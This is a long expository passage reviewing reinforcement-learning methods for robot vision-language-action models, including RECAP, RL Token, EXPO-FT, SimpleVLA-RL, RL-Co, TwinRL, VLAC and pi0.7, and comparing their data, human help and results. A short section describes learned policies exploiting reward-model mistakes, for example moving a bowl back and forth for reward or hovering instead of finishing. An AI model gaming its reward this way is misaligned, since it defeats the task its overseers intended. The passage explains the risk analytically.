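Suppose the policy grasps the portafilter at a good angle 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that 80 percent of the good grasps and 20 percent of the bad ones get a positive mark. Then 24 percent of all grasps are good with a positive mark, and 14 percent are bad with a positive mark. A policy that has learned these proportions perfectly will, when its input contains the positive mark, choose a good grasp 24/(24 + 14), or 63 percent, of the time. In general,

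π(a | positive, o) ∝ π(a | o) × P(positive | a, o)

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a in the recorded data and P is the chance that the action gets a positive mark. If the robot collected new data at 63 percent and the developers trained only on that, the next round would bring it to 87 percent. In practice they keep the old data as well, so progress would be slower.

If the recorded data contain no good grasps, the first factor is zero and the mark can't help. RECAP therefore has the same basic limitation as GRPO, the algorithm for language models that learns nothing from a group of wrong answers. The limitation is less severe for RECAP because an operator can take over and perform the missing grasp. A failed attempt can also contain actions with a positive mark, because the value function has learned from successful demonstrations to recognize progress.

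Amin and colleagues leave the mark out of 30 percent of the training examples, so the network also learns to act without it. They can then exaggerate the difference between marked and unmarked behaviour while the robot works. They do so only moderately, because too much exaggeration can make the movements overly aggressive.

After each round, they start again from the pretrained model and train it on the enlarged dataset, which keeps errors from building up over rounds. According to Amin and colleagues, one round of training averages about 200 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip.

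### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP by measuring the robot's success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour. The table shows how much the robot improved at each task after it had already learned from demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 300 per round for two rounds, all without corrections | Throughput up about 50%, success above 90% |
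| Fold varied laundry | 500 seconds | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, success below 90% |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 alone, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, success above 90% |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | 600 alone and 360 with interventions per round, for two rounds | Throughput doubled in the second round, success about 90% for folding and for labelling |

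Varied laundry was the only task that stayed below the 90 percent range. The robot practised on eleven kinds of item, and the score is for one of the hardest, a button-up shirt. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and then doubled in the second, although the success rate rose both times. Most of the failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

T-shirt folding is the clearest test of RL because nobody corrected the robot during practice. It is also the task where the policy's success rate was already close to the maximum before practice, so the main gain was in speed. On the other three tasks, corrections and RL both contributed to the results. An appendix to the 2025 version of the paper calls the 600 unassisted box attempts "demonstrations", probably by mistake, since the main text and the 2026 conference version both describe them as autonomous.

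The size of the improvement on espresso isn't clear either, because the paper and the web post on the same work contain claims that can hardly describe the same comparison. Amin and colleagues report in the paper that practice cut failures by about half, but in the web post they claim that it more than doubled the success rate. If the robot ended at around 90 percent success, halving the failures means that it started at about 80 percent, while doubling the success rate means that it started below 50.

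Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP on T-shirt folding with two other ways of learning from the same data, *advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) and PPO. AWR imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage, so it largely ignores the bad ones. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but folded slowly. PPO did poorly, and neither method clearly improved on the policy trained from demonstrations. PPO works best when it can collect fresh attempts after every small update, which is easy in a simulator but too slow on a real robot. The result therefore shows that RECAP makes better use of a fixed batch of robot data, but not that it is a better algorithm in general.

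Another experiment tested whether practice could remove one mistake. A T-shirt lay flat in a position from which the policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97 percent of the time. According to the main text, it learned this without any corrections. But the appendix to the 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for this experiment, alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones, so it isn't certain that the robot learned this on its own. The test also used only one shirt and one starting position.

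Physical Intelligence also ran the robots for hours at a time. One made espresso drinks for 13 hours, according to the paper, although the web post gives the times as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. Another assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory, and a third folded 50 items of laundry it had not seen before, in a home that was new to it. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but neither the paper nor the post gives a success rate for them.

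Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself. It trained a separate copy of the model for each task and tested each copy in the setting where it had practised. Like AlphaZero, RECAP is a general method that produced specialised models, and these tests did not measure whether one model can hold several such skills.

### Practising only the hardest seconds

Retraining a VLA with billions of parameters after every attempt would be slow. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), another Physical Intelligence study, instead kept the VLA fixed during practice and trained a much smaller network to adjust its movements. The study applied this method only to the part of a task that requires the most precision, which typically lasts 5 to 20 seconds.

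The small network needs the information that the VLA has extracted from the camera images, but the VLA's internal activity contains far too many numbers for a small network to handle. Xu and colleagues therefore trained an extra component to compress this activity into one short list of numbers, the "RL token". To make sure the token kept the important information, they required another network to reconstruct the original activity from it.

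The small network, or *actor*, receives this token, the position of the arms and the movement that the VLA suggests. It then outputs a movement of its own, which lasts a fifth of a second. A *critic*, which is a value function that also takes the proposed movement into account, estimates how likely the movement is to lead to success. Training minimizes the average of

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where a is the actor's movement, ã is the VLA's suggestion, x is the actor's other input and Q is the critic's estimate. The second term keeps the actor close to the VLA. If β is large, the actor does little more than copy the suggestion, and if β is zero, it can move in any way that the critic rates highly. When Xu and colleagues removed this second term, performance dropped more than after any other change they tried. With so many possible movements and so few attempts, the actor needs a sensible place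 to start.

The method was tested on four tasks: driving a tiny screw with an electric screwdriver, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. The robot first learned from 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task. It then practised for 400 to 1,000 attempts, producing 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. On the screw task, success rose from 20 to 65 percent. On the charger and Ethernet tasks, the vision-language-action model (VLA) was already fairly reliable, but practice made the critical part about three times as fast.

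The Ethernet task is the only one in any of these studies with a direct comparison of speed between the trained robot and people. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a web post on the same experiments, gives these median times for the insertion:

| Who or what controlled the robot | Control steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VLA before practice | 228 | 4.6 |
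| Expert teleoperators | 146 | 2.9 |
| Policy after practice | 66 | 1.3 |

Half of the trained policy's attempts were faster than any of the teleoperated demonstrations, which shows that RL can make a robot faster than the people it imitated. But those people were controlling robot arms from a distance, which is awkward and slow. The result doesn't show that the robot is faster than someone plugging in the cable by hand, which is the comparison needed to judge human-level performance. The times also leave out picking up the cable and bringing it to the port.

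Xu and colleagues compared four other methods on the Ethernet task. Two reached a similar success rate but gained much less speed. One imitated the operator's corrections, which limited it to roughly the operator's pace. The other, DSRL, trained a small network to choose the normally random numbers from which the VLA's action expert starts. In the earlier example of reaching around a mug, the starting number determines whether the gripper passes on the left or the right. DSRL can therefore pick the better of two movements the VLA already makes, but it has difficulty producing a new one.

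GR-RL, a 2025 method for lacing shoes, also works this way. As Xu and colleagues summarize it, GR-RL first imitates a filtered set of demonstrations and then uses RL to choose the starting numbers, while the VLA stays fixed. It threaded a shoelace successfully in 83.3 percent of attempts. Selecting among existing movements can evidently work well even on a long and delicate task, when the demonstrations contain the right movements.

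### Perfect scores after twenty minutes

*EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports even faster improvement. The Stanford University team started from π0.5, Physical Intelligence's open VLA, and worked on eight short tasks, including flipping a plastic fried egg with a spatula, hitting a pool ball into a pocket, putting a flower into a bottle and hanging up a string of lights.

At each decision, the VLA proposes eight short movements. A small *edit policy* makes a slightly changed version of each, and a critic picks the best of the sixteen:

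a* = the movement with the highest Q(s, a) among a_1, …, a_8 and a_1 + e_1, …, a_8 + e_8

where s is the current situation and e_i is the edit to movement a_i. The edits have a fixed maximum size, so a single decision can't stray very far from what the VLA proposed. But the VLA also keeps training on the data from practice, which lets its proposals shift over time. When Dong and colleagues froze the VLA, the robot didn't reach a perfect score within the same amount of practice.

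For each task, they recorded 10 to 40 demonstrations and trained the VLA on them until it succeeded about 40 percent of the time or more. Before practice, it completed 14 to 23 of 30 test attempts. After 14 to 35 minutes of practice on the robot (19 on average), it completed all 30 on every task.

A policy with a true success rate of 90 percent would succeed in all 30 attempts about 4 percent of the time, so a perfect score on one task is not conclusive. But the robot succeeded in all 240 attempts across the eight tasks, which would be extremely unlikely if its average success rate were even 95 percent. The main limitation is that the tasks were narrow. In the pool task, for example, the black ball always started somewhere along one fixed line. The tests used the same range of starting positions as practice.

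Reward made a large difference. When the robot only imitated the operator's corrections, it averaged 22 successes out of 30, compared with 20.5 before practice, and its successes on the pool shot fell from 23 to 14. Corrections show the robot roughly what to do, but sinking the ball depends on hitting it at the right speed, which the robot can learn better from the outcome of the shot.

These university researchers have released their code, so other groups can repeat the experiments. But they are not wholly independent of Physical Intelligence, because Chelsea Finn co-wrote both *EXPO-FT* and the paper on π∗0.6.

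### Comparing the amount of practice

The methods start from different skill levels and define practice time differently. For RECAP, the table gives the practice time as if every attempt had lasted until the time limit, so the true figures are probably lower.

| Method and task | Skill before practice | Robot time | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | Reliable but slow | Up to 33 hours | Demonstrations, labels, resets | About 50% more throughput |
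| RECAP, boxes | Partial success | Up to 320 hours | Demonstrations, labels, resets, corrections | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
| RL Token, screw | 20% success | About 5 hours | Demonstrations, labels, resets, corrections, handovers | 65% success |
| RL Token, Ethernet cable | Reliable but slow | 15 minutes | The same as for the screw | Faster than teleoperators |
| EXPO-FT, eight tasks | 47–77% success | 14–35 minutes | Demonstrations, success detectors, some resets, corrections | 100% in 30 attempts per task |

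Most of the difference in training time, from minutes to hundreds of hours, probably comes from the tasks. Folding, labelling and stacking a box takes minutes and has many stages, while inserting a plug takes seconds. A robot can attempt the insertion dozens of times while another assembles one box, and it learns from each result almost immediately. Short tasks also have far fewer actions between a mistake and the outcome, so it is easier to work out which actions led to the result. The table therefore doesn't show that EXPO-FT could teach box assembly in twenty minutes.

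Developers can also collect practice faster by using more robots. SOP, an online training system, updates a shared policy while a fleet of robots works. Ten robots can gather ten hours of experience in an hour, so a fleet shortens the wait for an improved policy. Using more robots does not by itself reduce the total amount of practice needed, which is what matters when comparing robots with human learners.

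### What people still supply

People contribute to all of these systems in several ways:

- **Demonstrations.** Every task in the table began with them, from 10 recordings for picking up a cube to as much as 10 hours for the tasks in *RL Token*.
- **A definition of success.** For RECAP and RL Token, people judged the attempts. Dong and colleagues wrote a separate program for each task. The one for the egg looks for yolk-coloured pixels inside the pan, and the one for the lights checks whether they are on.
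- **Resets.** Someone has to flatten the shirt again or put the fallen egg back in the pan. Some of the tasks in *EXPO-FT* reset themselves, such as dropping the plug at a random place before the next attempt.
- **Corrections.** Operators take over when the robot gets stuck or is about to make a serious mistake.
- **Handovers.** In RL Token, an operator decides during training when the VLA should pass control to the small network. The developers can later train the VLA to make this decision.

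Practice time on the robot understates how long it takes to teach a new task. In the Ethernet experiment, Physical Intelligence needed two hours to collect 15 minutes of robot data, and resets and other overhead took up the rest.

Corrections seem the easiest of these to do without. The T-shirt robot had none. In Dong and colleagues' standard egg and cube experiments, the operator intervened often at first and had stopped by the end of training. When they repeated the experiments with half as many corrections and with none, the robot still reached 30 out of 30 but needed considerably more practice.

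A new worker also gets demonstrations and advice, so needing help doesn't in itself make a robot a poor learner. But a worker can see whether an egg has turned over, and can pick it up from the floor, without anyone writing a program or standing by. Researchers are trying to automate both the judging of attempts and the resetting of the task. Until they succeed, someone has to set up each new task before the robot can practise it.

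### Does practice refine a skill or create one?

In all the main results, the robot could already do the task some of the time when practice began. Dong and colleagues wait to begin practice until the policy succeeds in about 40 percent of attempts. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise training language models at the edge of their competence. RECAP's mark makes good actions already in the data more likely, and the actor in RL Token stays close to the VLA's suggestions. It's not surprising that these methods mostly refine existing behavior, since they were built to do that.

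Robots trained by reinforcement learning can still produce movements that nobody demonstrated. Before practice, the robot in the Ethernet experiment would touch the port, back away, adjust and try again. Afterwards it pushed the connector in with one fluid motion, and if it missed, it kept up the pressure and wiggled the plug until it slipped in. Xu and colleagues found no wiggling in the demonstrations and attribute it to exploration. The robot could already do the task, but it found a new technique for doing it better. The language models that Yuan and colleagues trained to combine string functions similarly learned a new way of using abilities they already had.

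A real test of whether practice can create a skill would start with a policy that lacks it. The closest case here is Dong and colleagues' comparison with HIL-SERL, an older method that trains a small policy from scratch, with people stepping in to help. After the standard amount of training, the policy picked up the cube in none of 30 attempts. With more training, it succeeded in 27. On the pool shot, its successes rose from 1 to 13. So RL on a real robot can bring a policy from almost no success to fairly reliable success on a simple task.

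This result has two limitations. People took over during training to show the robot what success looks like, so it didn't have to find its first successful grasp by accident. The policy wasn't a foundation model, so the result is about the training method, not about how well a broadly trained system can learn. Training from scratch is also unreliable. HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task when Xu and colleagues tried it, which they attribute partly to their robot's faster control rate and greater freedom of movement.

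Dong and colleagues also ran their method without the pretrained VLA, using a network of the same design with random initial weights. It took longer but again reached 30 out of 30. They don't give its success rate before practice, and it may not have started near zero, because their usual procedure trains on demonstrations first. The result suggests that for simple tasks, broad pretraining mainly saves practice time. Pretraining presumably matters more when a task is longer or the surroundings vary more, but this experiment didn't test that.

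*EXPO-FT* is probably the most encouraging of these studies for the claim that a broadly trained system can reach human level through practice. A general VLA became almost perfectly reliable on eight tasks, with a few dozen demonstrations and about twenty minutes of practice on each. A beginner may need nearly as much practice to learn a pool shot. But nobody timed people on these tasks, and a person doesn't need twenty minutes to learn to pick up a cube. Much of the robot's success also came from the demonstrations, which brought it to between 47 and 77 percent before RL began. None of the studies let a pretrained VLA practise a task it always failed using only a reward, without demonstrations or corrections, so they can't show whether it would ever have succeeded.

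## Replacing human supervision with simulation and learned rewards

When a robot practises a task, someone usually has to stand by, reset the scene and judge the attempts, which becomes unmanageable for a thousand tasks. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eight robots together to move a bowl from a tray to a plate. Each robot needed 64 attempts, or 24.6 minutes of movement, before the success rate reached 80 percent, for a total of 512 attempts and about 3.3 robot-hours. A thousand such tasks would take about 3,300 robot-hours, or 17 days for eight robots running continuously.

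The human work is harder to reduce. If a person needed 30 seconds to reset the scene after each of the 512,000 attempts, the resets alone would take about 4,300 hours, or two years of full-time work. Longer tasks also need far more robot time. RECAP's espresso practice took up to 47 hours, so a thousand such tasks could take one robot more than five years of continuous operation.

The number of robots made little difference to the total. With two instead of eight, each needed 325 attempts, or 650 altogether.

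In simulation, a program replaces the robot, the person who resets the scene and the person who judges the result. Eric Jang, then at Google, added in *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021) that simulated experiments are easier to reproduce, raise fewer safety concerns and don't require anyone to maintain thousands of robots that wear down at different rates. Another approach is to keep the real robot but train a neural network to judge its attempts.

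### Practising in a simulator

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, applied the GRPO algorithm from language models to a VLA in simulation. Their method works like this:

1. Developers build a scene from 3D models of the robot, a table and some objects. They also write a program that checks for success, such as whether a can is standing next to a pot.
2. The policy attempts the task in many copies of the scene in parallel. Each training batch has 64 starting scenes, with eight attempts at each. After every chunk of actions, the simulator calculates how the objects have moved and draws a new camera image.
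3. The program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO compares the eight attempts from the same starting scene and updates the policy's weights.
4. After training, the developers run the policy on a real robot, with real camera images in place of the drawn ones.

A single update therefore uses 512 attempts, as many as the eight robots with the bowl needed in total. Some training curves in *SimpleVLA-RL* run to 300 updates, or about 150,000 simulated attempts, for a set of ten tasks. At 23 seconds per attempt, one real robot would need nearly 1,000 hours to make that many.

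The model Li and colleagues used, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs its actions as tokens, so the probabilities GRPO needs are easy to calculate. For flow-matching models such as π0.5, ReinFlow makes the probability possible to calculate by adding random noise at each step between the starting numbers and the finished action. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that PPO trains the action expert in such models only at the few steps used during the attempts, while imitation trains it at every stage between noise and action.

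The table gives the average success rates that Li and colleagues report. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 is a set for two-armed robots.

| Test | After imitation | After RL in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, 12 tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on a real robot | 17.5% | 38.5% |

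RL with one demonstration per task beat imitation learning with 50. RL also seemed to do less damage to other skills. When Li and colleagues trained the model on nine tasks and tested it on a tenth, RL improved performance on the tenth, while further imitation often reduced it to zero.

The real robot had no real-world training data at all, so the rise from 17.5 to 38.5 percent came entirely from simulated practice. But the robot still failed more often than it succeeded, and the results varied a lot by task. It stacked bowls in 70 percent of 50 attempts, close to the 76 percent that the method achieved on a bowl-stacking task in the simulator. It placed an empty cup correctly in only 10 percent, compared with 94 percent in simulation. (The paper's text names a different task, handing over a block, in place of the cup. The simulated success rate for that was 58 percent, so the gap is large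 either way.)

### Starting from zero in simulation

Cheap attempts might be expected to solve the problem of the first success. If a robot can try something 100,000 times, perhaps it will eventually get it right by accident. Li and colleagues tested this on five RoboTwin tasks by varying how many simulated demonstrations the model had learned from before RL:

| Demonstrations per task | Success before RL | Success after RL |
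|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 28.2% | 50.4% |

Without demonstrations of the tasks, the pretrained model never succeeded, so GRPO had nothing to learn from, as with language models.

RL did teach the policy some movements that were missing from the demonstrations. In all the demonstrations of moving a can to a pot, the robot grasped the can, lifted it and put it down. After RL, the policy sometimes pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", a push-driven shortcut. Like the wiggling of the Ethernet plug, it is a new way of doing something the policy could already do.

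The shortcut also shows how much depends on the program that checks for success. Pushing a can is fine, but pushing an open cup of coffee might spill it. If the program only checks the cup's final position, the policy won't be penalized for the spill.

### Keeping simulated practice tied to reality

A policy can do well in a simulator by relying on details that differ in reality, such as how a surface reflects light or how quickly an arm responds to a command. Developers often try to prevent this by varying the simulation so widely that reality looks like one more variation (*domain randomization*). They can also train a "teacher" policy that receives information only a simulator can provide, such as the exact terrain and contact forces. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only the real robot's sensors. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe this technique for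 walking robots.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, instead keep real demonstrations in the training throughout. Their method, RL-Co, starts by training a VLA to imitate 20 to 50 real demonstrations of a task and 1,000 simulated ones, which a program generates from the real ones. The model then practises in the simulator by RL, and each update minimizes

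L = L_RL + βL_SFT

L_RL is the usual RL objective, and L_SFT measures how badly the policy imitates the real demonstrations. The number β sets how much the demonstrations count. The second term penalizes changes to the weights that help in the simulator but make the policy worse at reproducing real movements from real images.

Shi and colleagues tested two VLAs on a real robot arm, with four tasks: putting an object in a bowl, pushing a cube of the right colour, and opening and closing a drawer. They plot success in the simulator only as curves, which rose substantially during RL for every task. The average success rates on the real robot were:

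| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, followed by RL in simulation | 64.0% | 66.1% |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. After RL, π0.5 closed the drawer every time and opened it in 65 percent of attempts, but pushed the correct cube in only 18 percent. Each drawer result is based on only 20 attempts.

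Real data was essential. When π0.5 learned to put objects in the bowl from simulation alone, it succeeded in 6.3 percent of real attempts. Varying the table and background textures in the simulator raised this to only 10.9 percent, while RL-Co, which also uses real data, reached 81.3 percent. The policy also needed simulated demonstrations. Without them, it had learned almost nothing after three million steps of RL in the simulator.

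The policy in RL-Co seems to benefit from practising and being corrected by reward, and not only from seeing more simulated examples. To test this, Shi and colleagues had a policy trained by RL record about the same amount of simulated experience with the drawer, then trained another copy of π0.5 to imitate the recordings. That copy opened the real drawer in 20 percent of attempts, compared with 65 percent for RL-Co.

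The method also takes fairly little human work. One person built the simulator for all four tasks in about a day. For the drawer, generating the demonstrations and running RL took another 11 hours of unattended computing. With 20 real demonstrations, the resulting policy did better than one that had imitated 200. Collecting those 200 took two working days. At four tasks a day, one person could build simulators for a thousand tasks in about a year of work, though tasks with less in common would take longer. Someone also has to write the rewards. For opening the drawer, Shi and colleagues gave the policy points for bringing the gripper near the handle, more points as the drawer opened, and a bonus at the end.

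### A digital copy of the workspace

In *TwinRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use simulation to prepare and direct practice on the real robot. They film the workspace with a smartphone, and software turns the video into a 3D model in about ten minutes. This "digital twin" lets them place the object anywhere on the table and generate demonstrations for positions that the real demonstrations don't cover.

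An early experiment in *TwinRL* shows why this helps. A small VLA called Octo learned to insert a block from 30 real demonstrations, all in one part of the table. In another part of the table, it never succeeded. Xu, Liu and colleagues then let it practise there by RL without human help. After about two hours, it still wasn't getting rewards consistently, even though only the position was new. This is close to the missing test of whether reward alone can teach a pretrained VLA a task it always fails. Adding 30 demonstrations from the digital twin raised success in the new area to 62.5 percent before any RL.

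In the full method, the policy imitates real and generated demonstrations and practises in the twin. The real robot then concentrates on starting positions where the policy often fails in the twin, with a person stepping in when necessary. On four tasks, including wiping a whiteboard, the robot needed about 20 minutes of real practice on average. In the final tests, it succeeded in 95 percent of attempts, including in areas without real demonstrations.

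The twin represents contact only roughly, because the software sets an object's position frame by frame instead of calculating it from forces. This may be why failed attempts in the twin didn't help. When real practice started with 20 successful attempts from the twin, the robot reached a 100 percent success rate after 3,500 training steps. With 40 failed attempts added, its success rate was 70 percent after 7,000 steps. Xu, Liu and colleagues think the simulated failures were too random to resemble a real robot's mistakes.

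### Rewards learned from video

Practice on a real robot still requires someone to decide whether each attempt has succeeded, as people did for RECAP. Zhai and colleagues trained a model called VLAC to do this for many tasks. VLAC takes two camera images and a description of the task, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs a number that estimates how much closer the task is to completion in the second image than in the first. The number is negative if the robot is further from finishing. VLAC also separately indicates whether the task is finished.

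The training data include more than 3,000 hours of video of people and about 1,200 hours of robot recordings. Nobody had to label them by hand, because Zhai and colleagues assumed that a successful video makes steady progress. For two frames at times i and i + Δt in a video of length T, the correct answer is

c = Δt / (T − i)

If a video has 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so c is 50 percent. The training set also contains pairs in reverse order, whose answers are negative. The answer is zero for pairs with almost identical images or with a description of a different task.

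Zhai and colleagues tested VLAC on videos from datasets it had not trained on. They measured how well its estimates of progress matched the true order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. In some tests, they also gave VLAC one example of the task being done.

| Videos | Without an example | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, a robot arm | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Dobb-E, filmed from the gripper | 0.47 | 0.74 |
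| RH20T, varied robot skills | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| EgoDex, human hands | 0.05 | 0.44 |

VLAC is therefore quite accurate on some unfamiliar robots but unreliable on others unless it is given an example. Without one, it did no better on the first two datasets than a method that simply prompts Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2024.

VLAC was still accurate enough to train a robot. A smaller version of it, used as the policy, first learned from nearly 100 teleoperated demonstrations. It then practised four tasks on a real robot, with the larger version supplying the reward. Within 200 attempts per task, the average success rate rose from about 30 to about 90 percent. In the final tests of ten attempts each, the robot scooped and transferred rice every time and unfolded a mat eight times. People still reset the scene. Extra demonstrations and other help raised the average a little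 further.

### When the policy exploits the reward

A policy trained by RL learns whatever earns the most reward, even if that means exploiting mistakes in how the reward is calculated. Suppose a network like VLAC gives +0.2 when the robot moves a bowl towards the plate but only −0.1 when it moves the bowl back. The robot gains 0.1 every time it moves the bowl back and forth, and could collect more reward that way than by finishing the task. If the network wrongly classifies the task as done while the robot is still holding the bowl above the plate, the policy may learn to hold it there instead of putting it down.

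Zhai and colleagues reduced the first risk by training VLAC on reversed pairs, and they checked its accuracy on videos played backwards. Videos of failed attempts are harder for VLAC to judge. Even with an example, its estimates rose somewhat during these videos, with a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.83 for successful ones. Some of this rise is probably correct, since a robot can make real progress before it drops something, but it also means that a failed attempt can earn a fair amount of reward.

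Zhai and colleagues don't report whether their robots exploited any such mistakes. The high success rates suggest that this wasn't a serious problem within 200 attempts. It could become one over longer training, because more attempts give a policy more chances to find a mistake. People would then need to check some of the attempts, though perhaps far fewer than all of them.

A *world model*, a network trained to predict what happens next, can replace both the simulator and the judge. Genie 3, for example, generated the scenes in which SIMA 2 practised finding things. For manipulation, *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SRPO, which uses a world model to score a robot's progress. Practising manipulation entirely inside a world model would be harder than searching a scene, because the model has to predict contact correctly. If the model shows a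 cup rising whenever the gripper closes nearby, the policy may learn to grasp carelessly.

### Whether robots will follow language models

The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robot learning to develop much as language models did. Developers first trained language models to imitate huge amounts of web text, then chose their data more carefully, and finally added RL, which made the models much more reliable at mathematics and programming. Vedder places robot learning between the first two stages. He thinks RL will have to make robots reliable enough at new tasks, because he considers it untenable for people to keep correcting them on every one. He is highly confident that the winning approach will be to recreate real scenes in a conventional physics simulator, practise there, and return to the real robot.

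As evidence that the two fields are converging, Vedder claims that GPT-6 Astra's pretraining included first-person video and teleoperation data, and that the model can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

The results from SimpleVLA-RL and RL-Co support the order he proposes. Simulated practice improved policies that had first learned enough by imitation, but did not improve those that hadn't. The analogy is weaker for the practice itself, because a mathematics problem is the same during training as afterwards, while a simulated drawer only resembles a real one. The policy that placed a cup correctly 94 percent of the time in simulation did so only 10 percent of the time in reality, a gap with no obvious counterpart in mathematics.

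Contact between objects is one reason for the gap. Shi and colleagues also tried RL-Co on inserting a peg 2 centimetres wide into a hole 2.25 centimetres wide. RL in simulation raised the success rate on the real robot from 32.5 to only 42.5 percent. Their simulator simplifies the shapes of objects and doesn't fully capture variations in friction, which matter a lot when a peg touches the edge of a hole.

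Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a shirt can bend anywhere, so even a coarse model with 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 numbers, and the simulator has to calculate how all of these points pull on and touch each other. The simulator for RL-Co handles only rigid objects, and neither SimpleVLA-RL nor TwinRL reports results on cloth or liquids. Shi and colleagues cite work that simulates soft objects to evaluate policies, but that is not evidence that a robot can learn to fold laundry in simulation.

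The successes with such materials come from practice in the real world. VLAC's robot learned to handle rice and a mat, and Physical Intelligence's robots learned to fold laundry and make espresso. Both of Physical Intelligence's RL methods, RECAP and RL Token, rely on real experience. One of the company's founders, Sergey Levine, discussed "why simulation is doomed to succeed" in a 2023 Imbue podcast interview, *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley*. Roboticists use the phrase to warn that a method can look successful in simulation because its developers also decided what to simulate.

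Practice on real robots avoids the errors in simulated physics, but it would be very expensive for a thousand long tasks. Vedder's approach therefore looks most promising for rigid objects and for tasks where the main difficulty is reaching the right place. For cloth, liquids and tight fits, robots will probably need a lot of real practice until simulators improve. Even for rigid objects, RL-Co needed real demonstrations and TwinRL needed practice on the real robot.

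## Transfer to new tasks and retention of old ones

A robot would need much less practice, real or simulated, if the skills it learned in one kitchen worked in the next and it kept them when it learned something else. The RECAP experiments tested neither transfer nor retention, because each copy of the model learned one task in one setting.

### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, tested two kinds of wheeled, two-armed robot in three real homes absent from the training data. The robots had to put things in a drawer, dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket. They made ten attempts at each task, most lasting two to five minutes. The score was roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half of the dishes in the sink got about 50 percent. Black and colleagues report consistent success in all three homes.

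To measure how much the variety of training homes mattered, they also trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They kept the number of different examples the same so that only the variety changed. Performance in unfamiliar test rooms generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test rooms themselves.

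In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Models trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings did much worse than models trained on the full mix, even when those recordings came from the test rooms.

These tests used new rooms and objects, but π0.5 had already learned the chores, such as putting dishes in sinks, from recordings of robots doing them.

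### What π0.7 receives besides an instruction

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026, and in October Physical Intelligence still listed it as its newest named model. Its prompt contains more information than those of its predecessors. During training, each example can come with:

- the overall task and the next sub-task
- the length of the recorded attempt, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps
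- a quality score from 1 to 5
- a label showing whether the robot is making a mistake at that moment
- up to three pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards
- the type of command to produce (joint positions or gripper positions)

An example in *π0.7* has the task "peel vegetables", the sub-task "pick up the peeler", a length of 8,000 steps (160 seconds), a quality of 5 and no mistake.

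The labels let the model learn from bad attempts without copying them. Suppose that in a third of the recordings the robot fumbles with a sleeve and takes twice as long to fold the shirt. A model that imitates all the recordings without labels will learn to fumble about a third of the time. Developers usually discard the bad recordings to avoid this, but those recordings also show what a tangled sleeve looks like and how to straighten it. With labels, the model learns that attempts with fumbling score lower and take longer.

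When the robot works, the developers always request a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile of recorded attempts at the task. This is similar to RECAP's positive mark, except that people supply the quality and mistake labels.

The developers tested the labels by ranking their T-shirt demonstrations by quality and speed. They trained eight models, on the best 30, 50 or 80 percent of the demonstrations or on all of them, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as worse demonstrations were added, while those trained without labels could get worse.

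A second model, based on an image generator called BAGEL, makes the goal pictures. It takes the current camera images and the sub-task, and draws the scene as it should look when the sub-task is done. An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the gripper should hold the handle, but a picture can show it. The robot gets new pictures whenever the sub-task changes, and otherwise every four seconds. Some of the goal pictures used in training were also generated, so the policy's training included the flaws of generated pictures.

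### Unfamiliar rooms and reversed habits

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot was given three to six instructions in a row, such as "tidy objects", "open furniture" or "wipe up a spill". π0.7 followed a considerably larger share of the instructions than π0.5 and π0.6.

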